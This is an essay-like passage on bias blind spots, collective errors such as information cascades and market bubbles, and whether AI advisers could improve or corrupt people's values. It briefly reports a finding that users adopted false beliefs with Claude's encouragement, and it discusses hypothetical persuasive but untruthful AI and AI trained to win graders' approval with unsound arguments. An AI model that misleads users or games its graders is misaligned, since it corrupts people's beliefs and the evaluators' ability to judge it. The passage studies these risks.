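In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people with greater cognitive ability had slightly larger blind spots. Yet people who claimed to be less prone to a particular error were generally no better at avoiding it. The New Yorker covered the research under the headline "Why Smart People Are Stupid". *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the magazine got it wrong. West and colleagues said that most cognitive biases are less common among people with greater cognitive ability. They found only that ability does not stop people from thinking they are less biased than others.

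Later studies have confirmed the blind spot more clearly than its link with intelligence. Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues replicated the original findings in 2021, after publishing their plans in advance. Scopelliti and colleagues found slightly smaller blind spots among people who reported higher maths scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test, or did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Mandel and colleagues gave people an ability test instead of asking for their old scores, and more able people had slightly larger blind spots in both experiments, with a correlation of 0.20. This was because they rated themselves as less biased in the first experiment and others as more biased in the second. These small, inconsistent results suggest that intelligence makes little difference to the blind spot.

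Open-mindedness doesn't seem to help either. People who said they were willing to consider evidence against their own beliefs had slightly larger blind spots in both of Mandel's experiments. They may have correctly judged themselves more open-minded than most people, and wrongly assumed that this protected them from every bias on the list.

Intelligence may also protect people less from the biases themselves than one might expect. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports that several classic biases are largely unrelated to intelligence when each person sees only one version of a problem. This makes sense because a clever patient will notice that an operation's survival rate and death rate amount to the same thing when shown both, but has nothing to compare when shown only one.

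According to Stanovich (2013), intelligence also has very little to do with "myside bias", which is judging evidence and arguments more favourably when they support one's own side. This weakens the hope that AI could reason people out of favouring their own group, because someone clever enough to follow a complicated argument against favouritism may still apply it only to other people's favouritism.

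### Are these biases really mistakes?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that many supposed biases are sensible, and that researchers have a "bias bias", a tendency to see bias where there is none. For example, a surgeon who quotes an operation's survival rate probably favours the operation more than one who quotes its death rate, so a patient who responds differently to the two figures may be picking up a hint about what the surgeon recommends.

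In another of his examples, many people think a tossed coin is more likely to land heads, heads, tails than heads three times in a row. If the coin is tossed exactly three times, they are wrong, because each result has a one in eight chance. But of the 16 possible sequences of four tosses, four contain heads, heads, tails and only three contain three heads in a row. People usually see more than three tosses, so their intuition may be a fair summary of what they have seen.

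Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose work Gigerenzer was criticising, had evidence that some errors are harder to excuse. In one experiment, people chose a sequence of colours and could win $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't come up unless the shorter one does, so it can't be the better bet. About two-thirds of people chose it anyway, presumably because it had more green in it. They could not have been responding to a hint or using a word in an unusual sense, and their choice reduced their chance of winning real money.

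Gigerenzer's objection therefore applies only to some biases. It doesn't apply to the doctor, because a free trip to the beach contains no information about whether a drug lowers blood pressure. It might partly apply to Marta, who has known her nephew all his life and the stranger for an hour. Hiring someone you know well can be a reasonable way to avoid an unpleasant surprise. But the rival builder has also known his own nephew all his life, so if the rule is sensible for Marta, it is sensible for him too, and she would be inconsistent to call it good judgment in herself and favouritism in him.

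### What reduces bias?

People can't usually correct a bias just by trying to be fair. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People tend to find fault with whichever study they dislike. The researchers told some participants to be as objective as possible, which made no difference, presumably because those participants thought they already were. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. This group no longer favoured the study that supported their side.

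This method, called considering the opposite, works without requiring people to find the bias in their own minds. Marta could ask whether her nephew's answer about scaffolding would have impressed her if the stranger had given it. But she has to think of asking, and someone confident of her own fairness may not bother.

Short lessons about a particular bias have had mixed results. Scopelliti and colleagues gave some of their 297 participants a brief article about the tendency to blame people's character for behaviour that their situation explains. All the participants then answered nine questions that tested for this error. The article helped most people but had no detectable effect on those with the highest blind spot scores. The researchers concluded that a large blind spot hinders training.

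Another possibility is that people with high blind spot scores improved less because they had fewer errors to correct. Among people who had not read the article, those with higher scores made fewer errors. The researchers' statistical model implies about four errors for someone with a score of 3 and about six for someone with a score of 0. After reading the article, both would make about three and a half. If so, people with high scores were partly right to think they were less biased than others.

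Longer training looks more promising. In 2015 Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported that a single session with a computer game, in which players made biased judgments and then got feedback, reduced the biases it covered by about a third. Most of the improvement remained two or three months later. Scopelliti and colleagues mention a related programme of training and feedback that reduced the blind spot itself by as much as 39%. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge found that business students who had played one of these games were 29% less likely to choose an inferior solution to a business case because it fitted their first theory. The students did not know the case was connected to the game, so they had apparently applied the lesson to a new situation. But the case was a classroom exercise in which they had no personal stake.

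Another remedy is to use AI to show people their own decisions as if someone else had made them. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), Begum Celiktutan, Romain Cadario and Morewedge asked people to make decisions that race, sex or age might sway, such as rating rental homes when they could see who the host was. Participants then judged how biased they had been, and how biased an algorithm trained on those decisions was. They saw more bias in the algorithm's decisions, even when these were identical to their own. They saw about as much bias in the algorithm as in other people, and those with the largest blind spots were the most likely to see more bias in the algorithm than in themselves. Participants were also more willing to correct biased decisions when they thought an algorithm had made them.

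This is strong evidence for the blind spot, since people judged the same decisions differently depending on who they thought had made them. It also offers a possible remedy, though it is less clear that the remedy lasts. The participants corrected decisions they had already made, and the experiments did not test whether they made fairer ones over the following months.

Marta could train a system on ten years of her hiring decisions and compare its scores for a relative and an equally qualified stranger. She would then be judging herself by a pattern of conduct, as she already judges other employers. But the system might make her look more biased than she is, as Glickman and Sharot's AI exaggerated the bias in the answers it learned from. If Marta noticed the exaggeration, she could use it as an excuse to dismiss the whole result, so she would also need to check the scores against her hiring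 records.

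## Can people avoid repeating collective errors by their own reasoning?

Marta may never notice that she favours her nephew, but a foreman with no relative among the candidates might. Other people often protect us from our own biases, unless they share them. Shared biases can lead to a collective error, a mistake that a group or society makes together, often because its members' errors have a common cause. People can correct some of these errors by unaided reasoning, which means thinking and discussion without advice from AI, including through institutions such as courts and scientific journals. They do it best when some of them don't share the error and the right answer becomes clear soon enough to learn from. These conditions are often met in science and forecasting but rarely in moral questions.

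### What a majority vote can correct

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, showed that a majority can be far more reliable than the people in it. Suppose N people vote on a question with one right answer and one wrong one, where N is odd so that the vote can't be a tie. Each has the same probability p of being right, and their errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If m is the smallest number of votes that makes a majority, the probability that the majority is right is:

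P = the sum, from k = m to k = N, of [N! / (k! × (N − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. Each term is the probability that exactly k people are right, and the part in square brackets counts the ways of picking those k people. With three people who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 0.6³ = 21.6% of cases and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%. *Marquis de Condorcet's Jury Theorem and Democracy* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2022) explains that we can add these probabilities because the two outcomes can't both happen, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

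If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. That falls to about 2% if each person has only a 40% chance of being right.

Voters' errors are seldom independent. A secret ballot stops people from influencing one another's votes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it can't remove the common causes of those votes, such as shared evidence and shared concepts. If a witness lies convincingly, most of the jurors will make the same mistake. If a drug company has flown every doctor in a hospital to a resort, a patient who asks ten of them about its drug will learn little more than by asking one.

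Suppose a shared bias lowers everyone's accuracy from 60% to 40% on 30% of questions. The majority of 101 people is then right about 0.7 × 98% + 0.3 × 2% ≈ 69% of the time. A larger group would do better on the questions the bias doesn't affect and even worse on those it does, so no group could be right more than 70% of the time. The average person is right 54% of the time. If people were that accurate on every question and made independent errors, the majority of 1,001 people would be right about 99% of the time.

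Adding people who lack the bias helps much more than adding people who share it. If 50 of the 101 voters were outsiders who were right 60% of the time on every question, the majority would get the difficult questions right about 49% of the time instead of 2%, and its overall accuracy would rise from 69% to about 83%. But nobody in the original group would know which questions were difficult, and people who don't see their own bias have little reason to invite outsiders.

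### How sensible people can all copy a mistake

A group can go wrong without any shared bias if its members copy one another. Suppose builders are choosing between two brands of sealant. Each builder tests both, and the test identifies the better brand 60% of the time. Builders can see what earlier builders bought, but not those builders' test results.

The first two builders buy brand A. The third builder's test favours B, but the two purchases suggest that two other tests favoured A, so she sensibly buys A. Every later builder reasons the same way. Economists call this an information cascade. From the third purchase on, nobody's test affects what anyone buys, so a thousand purchases are no better evidence than the first two.

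If builders trust their own test when it conflicts with a single earlier purchase, the first two both buy the better brand 36% of the time and both buy the worse one 16% of the time. Otherwise their purchases cancel out and the next two builders start afresh. Eventually a cascade begins, and it favours the worse brand in 16 / (16 + 36) ≈ 31% of cases. If 101 builders voted according to their own tests, they would pick the worse brand only about 2% of the time.

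In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a laboratory, with students who guessed which of two urns a ball had come from. In 2007 Jacob Goeree and colleagues reported that cascades often broke in longer sequences, because some people trusted their own draw instead of following the crowd, and that correct cascades tended to last longer. People who trust their own draw can therefore help the group even when doing so makes them more likely to be wrong.

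The builders could avoid the problem by publishing their test results. Similarly, people can say what they think about moral questions while still going along with what others do. If everyone in a town privately doubts that employers should favour relatives, but sees every employer doing it, each person may conclude that the others approve.

### Do traders learn from bubbles?

Financial bubbles are a good test of whether people stop repeating a collective error, because researchers can create them repeatedly in experimental markets. Researchers also know exactly what the shares in these markets are worth, which nobody knows on a real stock exchange.

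In one design, each share pays a random dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents in each of 25 periods and is worthless afterwards. The average dividend is 24 cents, so the expected value of the remaining dividends in period t is 24 × (26 − t) cents, which falls from 600 cents in the first period to 24 in the last. Traders who understood this, and trusted one another to understand it, should never pay much more than that value for a share.

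In experimental markets that the economist Vernon Smith and two colleagues reported on in 1988, inexperienced traders pushed prices well above the value of the dividends, and prices collapsed as the end of the market approached. When the same people returned for a second and third session, the bubbles shrank. This is one of the more reliable findings in the field. In *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025) ran 166 new markets with 1,544 people and confirmed that experience reduces bubbles, although only three of the 14 significant results they retested held up.

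Traders who have learned to avoid a bubble can still create another when conditions change. In *Thar She Blows*, Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008) took traders whose prices had settled near the right value, gave them much more cash and made the dividends less predictable, and the bubble came back. When traders repeated the new conditions, they still had some tendency to overpay in the third session.

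New people can also bring bubbles back. In *Double Bubbles In Assets Markets With Multiple Generations*, Deck, Porter and Smith (2014) divided 18 traders into three generations of six, who entered and left the market at different times. Prices rose when a new generation arrived with fresh cash and fell when an old one left with its cash, producing two bubbles in a single asset's lifetime. This happened even though the researchers had tested everyone's understanding and reminded them in every period what a share was worth.

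Experience may also teach traders less when they don't know when the market will end, since they may think they always have time to sell. In a market with a known end, they learn that a share will soon be worthless. In the main trading experiment of *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles* (Kopányi-Peuker and Weber, 2018), groups of six traded a share that paid an average of 5 points per period, while cash earned 4% interest, so the share was worth 5 / 0.04 = 125 points throughout. Traders knew only that each round would last between 25 and 40 periods. Large bubbles appeared in all three rounds, even when the researchers told people the share's value, and began earlier in the later rounds. Perhaps people had learned to expect a bubble and wanted to buy before it grew.

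Telling traders about earlier bubbles doesn't prevent new ones, according to Marginal Revolution's *Identifying and Popping Bubbles* (2009). But Deck and colleagues describe later studies in which bubbles shrank when traders saw a graph of the share's falling value, or earned money for stating that value correctly in each period. Changing the rules also helps. Bubbles nearly disappeared when traders received a single dividend at the end, and adding a futures market, where people agree now on a price for a later trade, had a similar effect. One reason may be that futures prices show traders what other people expect.

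How people space their practice may matter too. An exploratory study in *Are you experienced?* (2022) found that traders who practised weekly produced smaller bubbles in new groups and with a new asset than traders who did all their practice in one sitting. If that result holds up, people can learn something more general than how one market behaves.

Outside the laboratory, people get much less practice. Most people buy only a few homes in their lives, and many who buy in the next boom will have been children during the last crash. Even if history books describe that crash, few people may have learned from it. In 2005, shortly before the American housing market collapsed, 45% of first-time borrowers made no down payment, according to figures cited by Deck and colleagues. A society may do better to rely on rules, such as a minimum down payment, that work even when borrowers have no experience.

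### Is every society committing a moral catastrophe?

A society can commit a great wrong for centuries without most of its members noticing, whereas traders find out when a share is worthless. According to *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead’s writing on Bayesian Ethics*, the philosopher argues that past moral errors, such as the treatment of women and slaves, were widespread, correlated and confidently held. A majority vote makes things worse under these conditions.

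In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that our own society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing on a large scale, for which many members of society share responsibility. To illustrate the scale, he uses examples with about a million victims a year.

Williams's first argument is an induction from history. Nearly every society has oppressed people because of their race, sex or religion, fought unnecessary wars or accepted torture, and many of those responsible sincerely thought they were good. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks we are in much the same position, able to see our progress but not how much remains to be done. He adds that the first generation to get everything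 right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

The second argument is that there are many ways to be badly wrong. We might be mistaken about which creatures matter morally, how severely to punish criminals or how much we owe to the world's poor. Some of these errors have opposites that would be just as bad, so a society doesn't always have a safe option. If it fights fewer foreign wars, for example, it may abandon people to tyrants. Someone who is 95% confident that each of 15 practices isn't a catastrophe should be only 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46% confident that none of them is, if the risks are independent.

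That figure depends heavily on how confident we are in each practice, and even more on whether the errors are independent. At 99% confidence in each practice, the chance that at least one is a catastrophe falls from 54% to 14%. Suppose instead there is a 10% chance that our whole moral outlook is badly flawed, in which case each practice has a 50% chance of being catastrophic, and that otherwise none of them is. Each practice still has a 5% chance of being catastrophic, but the chance that at least one of them is drops to about 10%. The catastrophe would be much worse, though, since about half the practices would be wrong at once. Williams thinks his figures are conservative, because a full list would be longer than 15 and some of the possible errors exclude each other, which raises the total. But he doesn't consider how far a common cause would lower it.

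The induction from history is easier to believe but also has problems. Williams's argument assumes that there are moral facts for a society to get wrong, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks morality is only what each society accepts. The record may also be improving. 200-Proof Liberals' *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) cites the philosopher Michael Huemer's view that slavery, genocidal war and similar wrongs have become much less common. If so, we shouldn't estimate our own chance of catastrophe from the average of all past societies. But a decline in such wrongs doesn't show that none remain, and any earlier generation that had made progress could have made the same argument.

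A better way to resist the induction would be to explain why earlier societies went wrong and show that the explanation doesn't apply to us. *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* (2017) argues that nobody can show that their own moral judgments are reliable without explaining the errors of those who disagree. Slave owners, for instance, profited from slavery, and the enslaved could neither vote nor testify against them. Most adults in a democracy can now vote, but farm animals and future generations can't, and many of us benefit from cheap meat and fuel, so the explanation is only partly reassuring.

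Another objection is that many wrongdoers knew they were doing wrong. *Does Moral Philosophy Drive Moral Progress?* includes the worry that humanity "regularly and knowingly does the wrong thing", and that blaming false beliefs lets us feel more civilised than our ancestors. Thomas Jefferson called slavery a moral depravity but owned more than 600 people over his lifetime. If people knowingly take part in most catastrophes, there may be fewer undiscovered ones than Williams thinks, but better reasoning would also do less to end the known ones.

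Williams wants society to speed up moral and scientific progress, and to stay flexible enough to act on what it learns. For example, it could save money for reform and write laws that expire unless legislators renew them. The philosopher John Danaher replies in *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019) that these remedies could cause catastrophes of their own. If people have systematic moral biases, a freer exchange of ideas might spread the wrong ones faster. Revolutionaries have also led flexible societies into disaster, which is one reason to make constitutions hard to amend. Danaher's point is a fair objection to changing too fast, but not to looking for errors, because a society can examine its practices quickly without changing them as quickly.

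### What groups achieve without AI

Human reasoning is less hopeless than this suggests, because discussion can do things that voting can't. The clearest evidence comes from a logic puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other?

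The correct answer is A and 7, but most people choose A alone, or A and 4. A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could, because the rule allows a consonant to have an even number behind it. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil reported that 9% of students who worked on a version of this puzzle alone got it right, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

By Condorcet's formula, a majority of five people who were each right 9% of the time would be right less than 1% of the time. Only about 40% of groups would likely include anyone who could solve the puzzle alone. So the groups did more than count votes, and some probably solved the puzzle together when no member would have solved it alone.

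Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who study how people reason, explain this by arguing that reasoning evolved mainly to help people justify themselves, persuade others and judge the reasons others give them. On their account, people produce weak, one-sided arguments for their own views but are much more critical of other people's arguments. Someone reasoning alone therefore mostly finds reasons for what they already think, while people in a group that disagrees look for the flaws in each other's arguments.

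Mercier and Emmanuel Trouche tested this in 2016 with Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, whose card trick had led people to defend faces they had not chosen. The researchers asked people to solve reasoning problems and give their arguments, then later showed them one of those arguments as if it were someone else's. More than half of those who didn't realize the argument was their own rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if it was bad. This suggests that people who think a bias is someone else's are better at finding it than their own performance would indicate.

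Science works partly by organising this kind of criticism. For example, when Huber and colleagues replicated earlier studies of bubbles, the effects they found were on average only 2.9% as large as the original ones. The claims they could not confirm included ones about emotions, self-control and sex differences. Researchers had made a collective error about what causes bubbles, and other researchers exposed it without using AI to find it. But this took a large, deliberate effort and was possible only because anybody can run the experiments again.

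Forecasting offers faster feedback. In a tournament that an American intelligence agency began in 2011, thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as elections and wars. Philip Tetlock, who helped organise the winning team, reports that about an hour of training improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a year, and that forecasters working in teams were 23% more accurate than those working alone. Everyone could see who had been right and therefore whose methods to copy.

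Moral questions have no such result to settle them, and a group without disagreement can make its members reason worse. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had small groups of liberals from Boulder, Colorado, and of conservatives from Colorado Springs discuss climate policy, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterward, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, even in their private answers. Mercier and Sperber's explanation predicts this, because people who agree have nobody to find the flaws in their arguments.

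Moral reasoning's contribution to moral progress is also uncertain. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) argues that we have no idea whether it causes progress. The campaign against the British slave trade suggests that moral reasoning can at least rouse people with little to lose. But *Moral bias and corrective practices* (Anderson, 2015) argues that traditional philosophical arguments were largely ineffective in the American debate over slavery. Both sides accepted the Golden Rule, the principle that people should treat others as they would wish to be treated, but disagreed about how it applied to slaves.

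Anderson thinks that power distorts moral judgment, and that people correct the distortion better when the people it harms press their own claims. One country's history can't prove this in general, but the claim fits the arithmetic of the jury theorem. A parliament of slave owners could debate for decades and make the same mistake every time. Admitting enslaved people would add members who didn't share the owners' bias. Any biases they had would probably be different.

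### AI as a mediator

AI might help people disagree more productively. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment with the Habermas Machine. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about the conditions for fair public debate. Small groups of people in Britain each wrote their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the draft with the best predicted support. Members criticised it, and the system revised it.

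Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their opinions moved closer together. The revised statements also gave noticeable weight to minority criticism. The experiment is a useful early example of AI helping a group rather than persuading one person at a time. But the system looked for statements that people would endorse, without checking the facts. If every member of a group had the same bias, the most popular statement would probably contain it.

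More recent work has mostly studied one-on-one conversations with a chatbot, so it shows how AI can affect members of a divided public but not how well it can run their debates. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, had 811 Americans talk with GPT-4o for up to six minutes about support for Ukraine. A version of the chatbot designed to move them towards the middle of a seven-point scale reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points compared with another version, and some of the difference remained a month later.

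However, Walter had instructed the comparison chatbot to make people feel validated and leave them more confident in their opinions, so it was not really neutral. Part of the difference may have come from that chatbot keeping people at the extremes.

In a second experiment, AI, paid human persuaders and a plain list of arguments each reduced polarisation over immigration by about 10 points. The researcher had given the AI and the persuaders the same arguments that were on the list, so AI had less chance to win by supplying more facts, which is probably how it beat the champion debaters. This experiment also had no untreated comparison group, and it left out everyone whose views had started in the middle, so some of the movement could be regression to the mean. None of the three methods detectably changed how much money participants gave to someone who disagreed with them.

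A chatbot's manner seems to affect how people feel about their political opponents. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, found that 1,035 people held less extreme views after a chatbot argued against them than after an unrelated chat. When the chatbot also acknowledged their views and asked questions, they felt warmer towards people on the other side and were more willing to talk to them. If they do talk, AI could help people find the disagreement that good group reasoning needs.

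But AI is not always better than thinking alone. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, asked 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view, either with a chatbot or in an essay. Overall, the chatbot did not reduce hostility to opponents more than the essay did. People who defended their own view while the chatbot attacked it moderated their opinions more than essay writers did. However, people who argued against their own view with a chatbot understood the other side less well in the moment than those who did so in an essay. This may be because inventing the other side's case makes people think it through, whereas a debate gives them something else to concentrate on. Only 58 people wrote essays, so the comparisons with essays are rough.

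All these studies treat less polarisation as an improvement, but the middle position isn't always right, and people who recognise their society's collective error will usually look like extremists. In 1788 the British Parliament limited how many enslaved people a ship could carry, a compromise between banning the slave trade and leaving it alone. A chatbot that had moved everyone towards that position would have reduced polarisation, but it would also have weakened the abolitionists, who were right.

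### One adviser for everyone

A popular AI adviser could improve every person's judgment and still make a society more likely to go wrong, because people who follow the same adviser make the same mistakes. Suppose again that 101 people are each right 60% of the time and that their errors are independent. They can now consult an AI that is right 90% of the time. The table shows what happens as people become more likely to copy the AI. It applies Condorcet's formula separately to the cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong.

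| Chance that each person copies the AI | How often each person is right | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 98% |
| 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 25% | 68% | 92% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% |

If each person has a 50% chance of copying the AI, then when it is wrong, each person is right only 0.5 × 60% = 30% of the time, and the majority is almost certain to be wrong. In a large group, the AI's errors become the majority's errors once each person's chance of copying it is slightly above one in six. Each person would still have good reason to consult the AI, since it makes them more accurate, just as each builder has good reason to buy the popular sealant. The harm comes from many people relying on the same AI.

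The result changes if people already share a bias. The group that was right 69% of the time would be right about 90% of the time if everyone followed the AI. So a common adviser could help a lot with the errors that people can't correct by voting, provided it doesn't have the same bias. It may well share that bias, because AI models learn from human writing. And where the AI was wrong, people would replace an old collective error with a new one that nobody was used to looking for.

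Using several advisers would reduce the danger. If people divided evenly among three AIs that were each right 90% of the time, and the AIs' errors were independent, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. But competing AI models share much of their training data, so the real improvement would be smaller.

People could also write down their own answers before consulting the AI. In the example with independent errors, when the majority of those first answers disagreed with the AI, the majority would be right about 84% of the time. A court or hospital could investigate such disagreements. This would work only while people kept enough skill and confidence to reach an answer on their own.

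Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future of humanity, doubts that AI would end people's repeated mistakes. The market experiments somewhat support this doubt, because experienced traders went wrong again when conditions changed, and advanced AI would change conditions a great deal. Jefferson's example also supports it, since people can fully understand a mistake and keep making it.

In 2016 Sandberg, Nick Bostrom and Thomas Douglas also described the unilateralist's curse, a collective error that can occur even when people judge well on average. Suppose 20 laboratories know how to make a dangerous virus, and it would be a mistake for any of them to publish the method. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

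Independent judgment makes a majority vote more reliable, but here it raises the risk, because one laboratory's mistake is enough for publication. If all 20 laboratories followed one AI with the same 5% error rate, the risk would fall to 5%. They could reduce it further without AI by agreeing that nobody will publish unless most of them approve. At least 11 laboratories would then have to make the same mistake, which would almost never happen if they judged independently.

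## How could people tell whether an AI had improved their values or corrupted them?

Suppose Marta has discussed hiring with an AI every week for a year. She no longer favours her relatives and says she is glad, but she is judging the change by values the AI helped to form. If someone had asked her a year earlier whether she wanted to change, she might have refused, and her favouritism would have influenced that answer too. Since people are poor judges of their own biases, neither answer is strong evidence of whether the AI improved her values or corrupted them.

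### How much does approval prove?

Approval is good evidence of an improvement only if people approve of improvements much more often than they approve of corruption. Suppose an AI is equally likely to improve someone's values or corrupt them, and that 90% of the people it improves are pleased with the result, as are 80% of those it corrupts. The probability that a pleased person has improved is then:

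P = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

Marta's approval would raise the probability that the AI had improved her values only from 50% to 53%. If she regretted the change, the probability would fall to 33%, so we would learn more from regret than from approval. These percentages are invented, but Sharma and colleagues found that most users who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement expressed no regret. Resistance beforehand is also weak evidence, because people resist being talked out of bad values as well as good ones.

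The problem extends to arguments in general. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* considers a future AI that can argue far more convincingly than any human but is not reliably truthful. If its arguments were everywhere, finding an argument convincing would no longer be a good reason to believe its conclusion. People would then have less reason to trust even good arguments, including any that could free them from a real bias.

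The values people had before they met the AI may not be a reliable standard for judging the change, because those values also have a questionable history. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) gives the example of a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Someone who learns that they took the pill should stop trusting the belief, even though it might be true (one species of baobab does grow there). Evolution may have shaped people's values in a similar way. Loyalty to relatives helped people pass on their genes whether or not the relatives deserved it, so Marta has some reason to distrust her feeling that her nephew deserves the job.

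An AI could use this argument against family loyalty, but it would have to explain why the argument doesn't also apply to fairness. According to the philosopher Richard Joyce, whose work Dale and Saad discuss, people's moral sense as a whole evolved because it helped them cooperate. If evolution discredits all our values, that includes the ones we would use to choose replacements. Few people would accept that all their values are discredited, but anyone who rejects this conclusion needs another way to decide which old values to keep.

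### Is AI a better judge?

An AI might judge Marta's choice more fairly than she does because it has no nephew, but language models have biases too, some of them stronger than people's. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models' answers to 22 realistic dilemmas with those of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also showed more omission bias, the tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing to harm caused by acting.

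In a second experiment, with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral questions regardless of which choice "no" stood for, while people did not. If Marta asked whether she should withdraw the offer to her nephew, and then whether she should let it stand, a model with this bias might say "no" both times. Both biases also appeared in more natural dilemmas, where people showed neither, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

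*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models changed their answers when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials of ethical dilemmas that mentioned characteristics such as race or sex. All nine showed significant biases, though different models favoured different groups. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that models also tend to overestimate the moral concerns of Western countries and underestimate those of others. This would be a serious fault in an AI that advised people all over the world.

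Many of the models in these experiments are now well out of date, and newer ones may do better. But Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that removing a bias does not make a model neutral. They describe a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it swerves and hits one. A car with omission bias will drive straight on. Engineers could correct the bias so that the car swerves, but they would be taking a side on whether it is right to kill one person to save three. Similarly, anyone who "corrects" family loyalty in an AI adviser is deciding how much a nephew should count.

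AI has a big advantage as a judge because researchers can test it repeatedly. They can put the same dilemma to a fresh copy of a model a thousand times, with the labels swapped and the question reversed, and measure how much the wording matters. This is harder to do with a person, whose memory of the first version can influence her answer to the second.

Models can also find faults in their own answers when asked. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) had ChatGPT assign each word in a list to either Sara or John. It gave Sara every word about home and family, and John every word about work. When Hills asked "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes. In another conversation, it confidently answered a medical question about a disorder that Griot and colleagues had invented. When asked "Could you be wrong?" again, it replied that the disorder appeared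 to be fictional.

Hills ran each example more than ten times and got similar replies, but these demonstrations don't establish a success rate. The examples all involved answers with a known fault, so they don't show how often the question would make a model doubt a correct answer. They also don't show that the model knew why it had answered as it did. It may have looked at its list and guessed the cause, as an outside observer could. Such a guess would still be useful to Marta, who needs an outside view of her conduct, but she would have to remember to ask for it.

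### Can anyone train an AI to know better values?

Even an unbiased AI would need some way to find out which values are better, and nobody has a list of correct answers to check it against. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog nevertheless puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. The blogger reasons that people learned some philosophy even though evolution selected them for reproduction, and that AI developers could aim directly for philosophical skill.

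One of the essay's proposals is for philosophers to grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not the philosophers agree with the conclusions. The best AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. This relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce, which is plausible, since many people can recognise a great philosopher without being able to write like one.

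An AI trained on grades from philosophers would learn to produce whatever philosophers approve of. In *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael Dickens (2026) fears that training AI in philosophy would make it better at persuading people of false positions, because it is so hard to tell whether a philosophical position is correct.

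In a hypothetical case, an AI writes 1,000 moral arguments, of which 100 are sound. Philosophers approve 80% of the sound arguments and 20% of the unsound ones, or 80 sound and 180 unsound. Developers then train the AI to win more approval. It still produces 100 sound arguments per 1,000, but its unsound ones become persuasive enough to fool the philosophers 60% of the time. The philosophers now approve 80 sound arguments and 540 unsound ones. The approval rate has risen from 26% to 62%, which looks like progress, but the share of approved arguments that are sound has fallen from 31% to 13%.

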